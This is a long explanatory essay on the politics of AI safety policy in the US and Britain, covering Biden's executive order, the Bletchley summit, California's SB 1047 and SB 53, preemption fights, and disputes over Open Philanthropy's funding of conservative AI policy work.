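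In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reporting requirements permanent, with quarterly reports, but never finished it. Republicans promised in that year's platform to repeal the order, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the requirements. Because the order also dealt with civil rights and workers, its repeal doesn't show what Republicans thought of the reporting rule alone.

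### Access, influence and control

One of Politico's anonymous sources used the word "infiltration", which can describe very different degrees of power. A funder has access if the people it pays can reach officials, influence if those people change what officials decide, and control if it can determine the decision or punish officials for choosing something else.

There is very strong evidence that the fellows and advisers had access to policymakers. Fellows worked in all three Senate offices that Schumer had picked, and two attended his forum while journalists waited outside. RAND's experts testified to Congress and advised the White House.

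RAND probably influenced the executive order, though how much is hard to measure. Matheny was speaking to his own staff and may have wanted to impress them, but his account agrees with Politico's. RAND is less likely to have caused Biden to act at all. The White House already employed people who took these risks seriously, some of them from CSET, and it was under pressure from the excitement over ChatGPT. RAND's main contribution may have been to turn a general worry into something officials could measure and put in an order.

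There is much less evidence about the fellows. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on his licensing plan. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced the Gain AI Act, the chip bill that Nvidia later lobbied against. His office didn't answer the Washington Examiner's question about the fellow's part in the bill. Heinrich's and Young's spokespeople played down the fellows' role, but they would be expected to do that even if the role had been large. The fellows could have had a lot of influence or almost none.

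Money can also affect which questions researchers ask. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had pressed staff to present problems as catastrophic so that Open Philanthropy would keep funding them. The center replied that its work on large biological threats "long predated" its first grant in 2016. Other researchers would talk to Politico only anonymously because they feared losing money from the network. Their fear doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy punishes critics, but a funder that large can discourage criticism without threatening anybody, and it may hear fewer objections than it needs to.

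Speaking for Open Philanthropy, Berger replied that taking catastrophic risks seriously did not mean dismissing other research. He noted that people had called its pandemic work speculative until COVID arrived. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, thought the movement deserved credit for building expertise on AI years before most of Washington was interested.

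There is no good evidence that funded fellows and advisers controlled policy, and several events count against it. The government did not adopt licensing. Rounds had two aides paid by Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies, yet he told reporters he was unwilling to significantly slow American firms while Chinese ones raced ahead. The House Science Committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff when its leaders sent their skeptical letter to NIST. A new president ended the reporting requirements by signing an order.

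The critics' strongest remaining point is that funding could affect what Congress discussed, even if nobody gave fellows instructions, by making advice on some AI risks easier to get than advice on others. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI policy staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". A senator could easily get free help with catastrophic risk but had fewer offers of help with biased hiring software. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said technology-funded groups kept asking him to act on future dangers, while very few asked him to regulate facial recognition.

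### Britain's Conservatives and the question of party

In Britain, a Conservative government took up these concerns. In 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. He chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently warned against a race to build "God-like AI", to lead it. In a speech that October, Sunak repeated the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and said that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet.

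A week later he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The government also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which tests new models.

In a speech in London during the summit, Vice President Kamala Harris questioned the emphasis on extinction. She argued that AI's present harms can be existential too, for instance for an old man who loses his health coverage because of a faulty algorithm. Several other Democrats, all in Congress, had similar doubts. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina called the existential risks distractions that came from "the world of science fiction", and Cory Booker of New Jersey worried more about systems already in use. Mitt Romney, a Republican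 senator, said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it. He was not typical of his party, but Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, agreed with him, and on this evidence the split did not follow party lines in 2023.

The British case is good evidence against the claim that these ideas belong to the left. Sunak's right-of-center government wanted to attract technology companies, and it could adopt the ideas without changing its general politics. Sunak refused to rush into regulation and preferred testing, research and voluntary agreements with companies. People can worry about a catastrophe without supporting the remedies that American conservatives dislike most.

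The British case is weaker evidence that the ideas spread without the funder's network. Politico claimed that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI, though it gave no examples. If so, the same circle had persuaded a Conservative government in London and a Democratic one in Washington, and it would look more like a group that works with whoever holds office than an arm of one party. But British Conservatives generally accept a larger role for the state than Republicans do, and Sunak hoped that the summit would give Britain more weight in the world.

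Labour kept the British AI Safety Institute after winning the July 2024 election. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but kept the American institute at NIST. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names. The British one became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

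## California's SB 1047 and the split inside both parties

Congress passed no law on advanced AI in these years, so people who wanted binding rules turned to the states. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California. Biden's executive order had only required companies to report their plans and test results, whereas Wiener's bill would have required them to take precautions against a catastrophe and let the state sue them if they didn't. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill that August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

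Support for the bill didn't follow party lines. Several of California's best-known Democrats in Congress opposed it, while Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that July, supported it.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. The operation count matched the main threshold in Biden's order. The cost test protected smaller developers because, as computing gets cheaper, many more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on extra data) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

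The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from an AI that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers had these main duties:

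- Before training, they had to secure the model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write and publish a safety plan.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
- From 2026, they had to hire an outside auditor every year. They also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

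The bill let only the attorney general sue over an unsafe model. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat. Employees whose company punished them for reporting a danger could ask a court to intervene.

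Wiener had already weakened the bill to get it through the Assembly. Nathan Calvin lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He worked for one of the bill's sponsors, but the Los Angeles Times (2024) separately reported several of the same changes.

| Before August 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|
| Civil penalties even if a violation did no harm | Civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat |
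| Perjury for false safety certifications | No new criminal penalty |
| A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
| "Reasonable assurance" that a model was safe | "Reasonable care" to prevent harm |
| Developers specify their tests before training | Developers record their tests before release |

The change to "reasonable care" was probably the most important one for companies. This is the usual standard in negligence cases, and it requires the precautions a reasonable person would have taken, so a developer could meet it and still have an accident.

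### The sponsors and their money

Advocacy groups in California can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. A State Assembly committee analysis lists three sponsors of SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the charity that organized the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth group founded by teenagers; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Dustin Moskovitz and others, helped start Economic Security California Action's parent organization.

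Open Philanthropy recommended more than $10 million in grants to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023. The center had also received $6.5 million from FTX before the exchange collapsed. Both funders' money went to the charity, not to the separate 501(c)(4) group that sponsored SB 1047. Open Philanthropy's grants therefore don't measure spending on lobbying for the bill, which sponsors report to the state in separate filings. The grants could still have helped the campaign indirectly, since a charity with a secure research budget can leave other donors free to pay for advocacy.

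Personal ties also played a part. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists, published an account of the campaign based mostly on anonymous supporters. Its author knew someone who had explained AI risk to Wiener early on. The account also describes how the bill came to include the progressive sponsor's own project, a public computing cluster for academics called CalCompute. SB 1047 was therefore partly a deal between AI safety advocates and economic progressives from the beginning.

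### How opponents used the ties

Opponents in the technology industry portrayed the bill as the project of a small, rich movement with eccentric beliefs about the end of the world. Their most specific complaint was that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded an AI safety company, Gray Swan, and could profit from a law that made developers test and audit their models. Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan. According to Astral Codex Ten, he also said he had turned down about $20 million of equity in Musk's xAI, which he advises.

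The complaint about Gray Swan was reasonable, and giving up the stake was a good answer to it. The broader argument about effective altruism is weaker. The movement's influence may explain why the bill dealt with mass casualties rather than, say, biased hiring software, but it has little bearing on whether the audits were a good idea.

Some opponents also called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies. Supporters pointed out that three of the biggest, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it. Other attacks misdescribed the text. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the idea that developers could go to jail just for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings explained that perjury requires willfully stating something one knows to be false, and the August amendments then removed the perjury clause. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that a "kill switch" would destroy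 open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download. The final bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But a developer can't control what people do with a model they have downloaded, so it might still have thought the legal risk of releasing one too great.

### Who stood where

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, had co-signed the skeptical 2023 letter to NIST about AI safety research. In August 2024 she warned Wiener of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California, CoinGeek reported. She and seven other California House Democrats then urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, also opposed it.

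The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI expected the bill to hamper innovation because it would regulate how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them. OpenAI added that national security risks were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic had objected to the new agency and to allowing lawsuits before any harm occurred. Fortune (2024) reports that after the amendments, Anthropic told Newsom the bill's benefits likely outweighed its harms, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement. Musk's support was unusual because xAI expected to build models large enough for the bill to cover. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, mainly because its members feared that AI would copy them and take their work.

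The parties were easier to tell apart in the legislature. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists four sponsors, all Democrats. The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, so at least seven of its eight Republicans either voted for it or didn't vote. The Assembly passed the amended version 48 to 16 in August. The names in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* show that 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Another 16 Democrats voted no or didn't vote, which has the same effect because a bill needs a majority of all members to pass.

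The Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30 to 9. Nine senators were Republicans by then, so this was probably a party-line vote. Republican opposition seems to have grown over the summer even though the bill had become milder.

Voters were less divided. After opponents published a poll with very loaded wording, people from both sides agreed on a fairer version. In that version, Californians favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans, according to Astral Codex Ten. Few voters would have known the bill's details, so the poll is better evidence of support for the general idea than for this text.

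### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while small, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would hold large systems to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not they made important decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on more evidence, but he agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe. He thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

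Newsom's point about small models has some merit, but it was an odd reason for a veto. Most opponents had worried that the bill would reach too many developers, and covering small models would have extended it to more. Supporters replied that regulating uses does little against terrorism, because a terrorist who adapts a model will not follow California's rules. Senator Wiener's office said the veto left companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

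Many supporters believed Newsom had given in to rich technology investors. Astral Codex Ten names Ron Conway, who helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. That is possible, but the account relies on anonymous allies of the bill, and Newsom may have agreed with the investors anyway.

The blog also looked at share prices to test the claim that SB 1047 would devastate the industry. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised AI shares by about a third of the damage investors expected. Four large AI-related stocks rose by about 0.5 percent on average that day, the same as the NASDAQ index. Investors evidently did not expect a disaster for the largest companies, although one day of trading can't rule out a smaller cost or harm to startups that aren't publicly traded.

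### The later state laws

Newsom appointed experts, including Li, to study the question, and Wiener used their recommendations in a new bill, SB 53. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, called the bill a "trust-but-verify" approach. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a September 2025 California State Assembly analysis.

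Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he was evidently willing to accept a law based on model size if its requirements were lighter.

The coalition behind SB 53 was similar to the one behind SB 1047. Encode and the progressive economic group were sponsors again, joined this time by the Secure AI Project, a safety group. Unions, Anthropic and TechEquity Action, the advocacy arm of Catherine Bracy's group, supported the bill. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it", and David Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy".

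New York came next with the RAISE Act, sponsored by two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The state senate passed it 58 to 1 in June 2025, so most Republican senators must have voted for it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. One difference is that it gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois followed with SB 315. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states.

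### The fight over federal preemption

Technology companies now faced several state laws and wanted preemption, a federal law that would override the state ones. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulations into Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the effort to keep a version of the ban in the Senate's bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it.

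The vote exaggerates how much senators agreed. Cruz had nearly settled on a five-year ban with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew and sponsored the amendment to remove the ban. Once the ban was clearly going to lose, even Cruz voted with her. Still, several Republicans had real objections that did not depend on a fear of extinction. Blackburn wanted to protect children and Tennessee's musicians, and Josh Hawley of Missouri distrusted large technology companies. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors defended the right of states to make their own laws.

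In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the companies still needed legislation.

In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered a compromise. Their draft Great American AI Act would have created a federal version of the strongest state rules for advanced AI and increased funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in exchange for preempting many state laws. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht describes how leading AI safety groups forcefully rejected it. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that focused on preemption and barely mentioned the draft's safety rules.

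Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the groups' allies constrained them. To defeat the ban, the groups had joined a coalition ranging from Democratic activists to right-wing populists. Many of its members, such as unions and child safety campaigners, would never trade state laws for federal rules about catastrophic AI. He concedes that the groups had reason to wait, because growing public concern might get them a better deal later, and that the bill probably wouldn't have passed anyway. The episode is hard to describe as partisan, since safety groups attacked a Democrat to keep an alliance that included Republicans.

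### Did Democratic states make AI safety a Democratic cause?

After the 2024 veto, some disappointed supporters talked about allying with unions and AI ethics campaigners to back a much broader bill. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047 and later worked on AI in Trump's White House, warned that AI safety could become "just another generic left-wing cause". He thought most safety advocates were optimistic about technology and wary of heavy state intervention, and he wanted them to pursue audits, transparency and whistleblower protection separately. Astral Codex Ten replied that SB 1047 had already been the compromise, and that concessions had won over hardly any opponents. It also noted friendly coverage in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, but acknowledged that the article's author was an effective altruist.

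The state laws gave Ball's warning some support. A Republican who first heard of AI safety through them would see Democratic sponsors, Democratic governors and union endorsements. In California's final Senate vote, Republicans who had let a stronger bill pass in May apparently voted against a weaker one in August, which suggests that these associations can matter. Once the laws existed, Trump's plan for preemption gave his supporters a reason to oppose them.

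But the Democratic label also has other sources. Before SB 1047 reached its final votes, Republicans had already promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order. California was an obvious place to start regulating AI because many leading AI companies are there. Republican legislators took up the subject too. In Utah, Doug Fiefia proposed a transparency bill for advanced AI in 2026, but it stalled after the White House opposed it. Pressure from Washington may therefore be one reason the best-known laws come from Democratic states.

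## The dispute among insiders over funding conservative AI policy work

In 2024 several effective altruists began to complain that Open Philanthropy couldn't, or wouldn't, pay conservatives to work on AI safety. Such funding was one obvious remedy if Republicans were coming to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. The complaints followed a decision by Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, to stop funding several kinds of work. The argument took place mostly in comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, among people who largely shared a fear of an AI catastrophe.

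### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one program. It would also stop entering new fields for the time being. It said that rapid expansion had overstretched its leaders, and that they wanted to concentrate on work they felt more committed to and had time to follow. Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision. Good Ventures conceded that it was very likely passing up significant chances to do good, and hoped other donors would take some of them.

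The announcement didn't name the areas. Forum members worked out that they included the welfare of wild animals, shrimp and insects, and "digital minds" research into whether AI systems could have moral status. Good Ventures also stopped supporting several groups from the rationalist community, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Conservative AI policy wasn't on the members' list.

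Dustin Moskovitz answered questions at length under *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024), the forum post in which Open Philanthropy's chief executive shared the news. Many readers concluded that he was protecting his reputation. He objected that this was too narrow, because energy, attention and political influence were all scarcer for him than money. He also felt responsible for what he paid for, and didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed. He was anxious, too, about retribution for his national political work, which he described as a stressful sideline and arguably not part of EA.

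Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco. In 2019 he and Cari Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, the city's progressive district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many locals blamed the couple for him. A public clarification barely helped. This unwelcome association was with the left, so his wish to avoid such associations doesn't by itself imply a bias against conservatives.

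### From "funds" to "recommends"

Before these changes, people could say "Open Philanthropy funds X" without misleading anyone, because Good Ventures paid for nearly everything Open Philanthropy recommended. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, suggested dropping the phrase. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant and now worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, agreed. His team might recommend a group to Good Ventures, to some of the more than 20 other donors it advised on catastrophic risks, or to both.

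The other donors had their own preferences and declined most of the recommendations they received. Muehlhauser said the team had still helped move tens of millions of dollars from them in the past year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had just dropped. Habryka thought Muehlhauser was understating the change, because a grantee used to need only one approval, which it almost always got. Now a group that Good Ventures didn't want had to hope that one of several donors with weaker ties to Open Philanthropy would like it.

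They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team. Later figures suggest that Habryka's estimate was too high for the organization as a whole. Other donors gave more than $100 million on its advice in 2024, which would be roughly a seventh of the total if Good Ventures gave about $600 million, as Habryka assumed. But Habryka was counting only money that would not have gone to the same groups anyway, which is hard to measure. He also admitted that he knew less about AI governance, the field in dispute.

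### Habryka's claim and his evidence

Habryka wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He thought this was because Moskovitz, a large donor to Democrats, did not want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing. Habryka expected the restriction to polarize the whole field, because a policy group that believed it could lose all its funding by working with the right would avoid doing so, even if nobody told it to.

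He called his account partly speculative and warned that he was more likely than usual to get details wrong, because the people involved had reasons to keep their motives vague. He believed that many of the staff would have loved to support conservative groups but couldn't because of the donor. He accepted that Open Philanthropy funded bipartisan work such as the Horizon fellowship, but predicted that Horizon's funding would be at risk if a prominent Republican alumnus publicly credited it, but not if a prominent Democrat did.

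Most of his evidence came from conversations. He said several people who worked at Open Philanthropy or closely with it had told him that it was very hesitant about anything "right-coded", meaning right-wing in appearance. This is hearsay, but from people in a position to know. When somebody asked for examples of projects that had lost out, he replied that he knew of some only privately and didn't feel free to describe them.

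Habryka's own organization was another part of his case. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarizes a podcast in which he argued that, from around mid-2023 or early 2024, a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead.

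Lightcone's loss is good evidence that a group could lose its grants because of its associations, even if it worked on a problem Moskovitz cared about. Moskovitz more or less confirmed this when he said he could not get to know every grantee and had needed to make the cuts in "broad strokes". But Lightcone is neither a conservative group nor a policy group. Moskovitz said he disliked the rationalists' habit of judging a person's ideas separately from that person's other opinions, which he thought made room for fringe views. Another forum member suspected that the real problem was racist claims about "human biodiversity", which some people on the edges of the community promote. A donor could refuse any association with such claims and still be happy to fund a Republican think tank.

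Habryka had also lost money through the decision, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But a commenter who was much more comfortable than Habryka with networking and compromise agreed with him about the right. The commenter suggested testing groups that call themselves bipartisan by asking what share of their staff is Republican. The commenter allowed that a staff that is 90 percent Democratic can do real bipartisan work, but said some such groups have hardly any Republican contacts and only a shallow grasp of what Republicans think.

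### Asking an AI model to read the grant list

Habryka also tried to check his claim against public records. He gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's grants since January 2024 and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-center U.S. political organization. The model found none. Another forum member wondered whether it would find any left-of-center ones, so Habryka asked what fraction of the grants went to left-of-center policy work by the same standard. The model picked out 11 of 151 grants. Those 11 were worth $6.4 million, or about 4 percent of the money.

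The problems with the second answer are a good reason not to rely on the first. The model's stated criterion was to count only American organizations doing policy work, but its 11 grants included advocacy for foreign aid in South Korea, economic reform in India and disease control paid for by Japan. It counted the Clinton Health Access Initiative twice, and a consulting firm once, because Democratic politicians had founded them. It also counted two groups that want cities to allow more housing, a cause with supporters in both parties. Without the housing grants and the work on other countries, global health and aid, little remains except $2.5 million for a trade association of plant-based food companies. None of the 11 grants was about AI. Habryka himself was unimpressed by the answer and thought it had missed some left-leaning AI grants.

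The method has other weaknesses:

- A list of grants says little about the recipients' politics, so the model had to rely heavily on what it associated with their names.
- Habryka first asked whether any grants fitted the description, and then what fraction did. The second wording assumes that some do.
- If staff sent a conservative group to another donor, the grant might not appear on the list at all.
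- Most of the 151 grants had nothing to do with American politics, so the number that could have gone to a conservative AI group was small.

Suppose, for example, that one in 20 of the AI policy groups worth funding is conservative, and a funder picks 20 grantees from a large pool of these groups without regard to politics. The chance that it picks no conservative groups is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. Habryka's result is consistent with his claim, but it would also be fairly likely if he were wrong and the funder were neutral.

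### The denial and the counterexamples

After someone reposted Habryka's claim on the EA Forum, the leader of an organization, whom TimothyTelleenLawton identifies as Zach, replied only "This is false." Habryka was annoyed that Zach gave no evidence and seemed to expect readers to defer to his position. He suggested that Zach could fairly have written that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant about right-leaning political groups, but had no absolute ban, and that a strong enough proposal could often succeed. This is much weaker than Habryka's original claim, and probably closer to the truth.

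Other members supplied the evidence that Zach had left out. One pointed to Civita, a Norwegian think tank that Open Philanthropy funded to build conservative support for foreign aid. Habryka reasonably replied that he had meant American politics, where "right of center" means something different and Moskovitz's party ties matter.

The American examples were better. Open Philanthropy had made three grants for immigration policy to the Niskanen Center, which began as an offshoot of the libertarian movement, though the member who mentioned it considered it centrist. In 2021, Open Philanthropy had also supported a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union, which organizes CPAC, the best-known annual gathering of American conservatives. The American Conservative Union grant shows that Open Philanthropy had funded the American right at least once.

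None of the three bears directly on AI policy in the United States. The grant to the American Conservative Union also came from a program that Open Philanthropy ended in 2021, well before the period Habryka was complaining about. It shows that the organization's leaders and Good Ventures had no objection in principle to a conservative grantee when they thought one was useful, but not what they were willing to do for AI in 2024. Nobody in the thread named a right-of-center American group that had received money for AI work.

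### Muehlhauser's answer

Muehlhauser gave the fullest reply from Open Philanthropy in a forum post at the end of 2024, shortly after Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risks from AI was neither a liberal nor a conservative goal, and that almost all the American work his organization funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But he acknowledged that most people in AI governance, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left of center and knew more people on that side. He therefore considered work that engaged conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects to several funders.

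A reader asked Muehlhauser whether it meant anything that he hadn't mentioned Good Ventures in that sentence. He confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team some time earlier that it didn't think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundary was fuzzy, might move, and was far from excluding everything slightly right of center. Someone else asked which kinds he meant, but the thread contains no answer.

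He didn't think the restriction should affect what people did, because good projects were scarcer than money. His team had searched for years for conservative projects that would reduce catastrophic risk and had found only a few that met its standard. Donors had millions of dollars ready, perhaps tens of millions. He encouraged anybody who wanted to start or expand a right-of-center group to apply. He also pointed out that Good Ventures funded plenty of work with Republicans, for instance through Horizon, and would probably fund more now that Republicans controlled the government.

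Habryka was right that the main donor treated some conservative work differently, but he was wrong about how much it excluded if Muehlhauser's account is accurate. Nobody at Open Philanthropy described an equivalent limit on left-of-center AI advocacy. Paying a nonpartisan charity to place fellows with Republicans is different from paying a conservative organization to argue for AI safety in its own terms. Horizon's record is therefore good evidence against the charge that Good Ventures avoided Republicans, but not against the narrower complaint about conservative groups.

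Muehlhauser did not give Good Ventures' reasons. Moskovitz's comments about responsibility and limited energy would explain the restriction, and so would Habryka's theory that Moskovitz wanted to protect his standing among Democrats. Some people would have approved of the second motive. During the 2024 presidential campaign, one longtime safety researcher, speaking only for himself, defended Open Philanthropy on openly partisan grounds. He argued that the election mattered greatly for AI and that Open Philanthropy was right about which candidates were better, so it would be reasonable to give up a good deal of AI safety funding for more political influence. Habryka objected that a funder that avoided one party and hid the fact would give everyone else a false picture of the field.

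The reader who had noticed the omission took a milder view. He saw nothing wrong with donors refusing to pay for work that conflicts with their values, but he thought a funder this dominant had to be open about its limits, because other people plan around them. Someone who learns that nobody will pay for a certain kind of work might decide to earn money and fund it instead of trying to do it.

According to a comment added to *An update from Good Ventures* in October 2025, Good Ventures was now open to a wider range of right-of-center AI policy grants, which it would consider case by case, and to funding work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy didn't regard this as a big change, because it could now turn to other donors. It hoped to develop clearer guidelines later.

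### A shortage of projects or of incentives

Habryka disputed that good conservative projects were simply scarce. He argued that people choose what to work on partly based on who will fund it, so a funder that avoids a field for years should expect few good applicants there. He also thought Open Philanthropy rarely met people who could do the work because of its past choices about whom to fund and befriend. He knew of one or two right-leaning projects that had eventually found funding, and said Open Philanthropy's involvement had, if anything, slightly hurt their chances.

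Muehlhauser asked Habryka to send him any promising people. He said that being right of center counted in a project's favor, but guessed that his team had still thought the projects Habryka had in mind were weak.

The two explanations are compatible, because the way the money was arranged could itself have caused a shortage of projects. Suppose, for illustration, that Open Philanthropy recommends a conservative group to three outside donors, and each independently accepts 30 percent of its recommendations. The group's chance of finding at least one donor is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. A group that suited Good Ventures historically had a more than 99 percent chance of funding once Open Philanthropy's leaders had approved the grant. A founder who could start either kind of group would be sensible to choose the kind that suited Good Ventures. But if donors were as eager for conservative projects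 as Muehlhauser reported, they would accept far more than 30 percent, and most of the difference in funding chances would disappear.

Habryka also had a worry that is harder to test. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff would slowly become biased against projects that Good Ventures' donors disliked, because they have to stay on good terms with Good Ventures. Their standard would then seem neutral to them but be too strict for conservatives. In reply to a related point, Muehlhauser said that his colleagues often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and that they had never decided by majority vote.

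Better data could settle much of this:

- How many right-of-center groups applied for AI policy money, and how often did staff recommend them, compared with other applicants of similar experience?
- Of the conservative groups that staff recommended, how many got the money, how much did they get, and how long did they wait?
- How many people thought about starting such a group and gave up because they expected no funding?

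Open Philanthropy's files should contain the answers to the first two questions, and a survey could address the third. Outside reviewers could also score old applications with the political details removed. If they agreed that the rejected conservative projects were weak, and most of the recommended ones had found money quickly, Muehlhauser would look right about the projects that reached him. Testing Habryka's point about people who never applied would still require the survey. Funders have good reasons to keep applications confidential, but they could publish totals without identifying anyone.

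The October 2025 change also provides an imperfect test of Habryka's view that money creates applicants. If more good conservative projects appear now that Good Ventures will consider them, that would support his view. But Republican interest in AI was already growing for other reasons, so an increase wouldn't prove that the new policy caused it.

### The complaint about an insular circle

Jason Green-Lowe made a broader criticism of the people who choose AI safety grants. He ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules and closed in 2025 after failing to raise enough money. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others had turned it down.

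Green-Lowe looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders and found none who had been a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. Only six had any experience in philanthropy outside EA. He described a typical career as moving from AI safety research to an EA organization and then to an EA grantmaking team. He estimated that these teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, and thought this explained why the field funded about three researchers for each advocate working on American AI policy.

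He argued that inexperience would matter less if grantmakers could learn from their results. But a funder trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may never find out which research paper or meeting with a senator helped, so its staff can repeat the same mistakes for years without knowing it. He contrasted this with the grant competitions for homelessness services that he ran for five years. Applicants knew in advance that they could earn, for example, up to eight points for providing the apartments they had promised and up to three for getting clients health insurance, and judges published the scores afterward.

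By comparison, Open Philanthropy rejected Green-Lowe's center in a polite email without scores. The funder praised the center's work on policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes", and considered its lobbying record too weak to meet an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups. Green-Lowe didn't know what record would have been strong enough. Open Philanthropy did publish general criteria, such as track record and strategic judgment, but weighed them as a whole and didn't say how much each counted.

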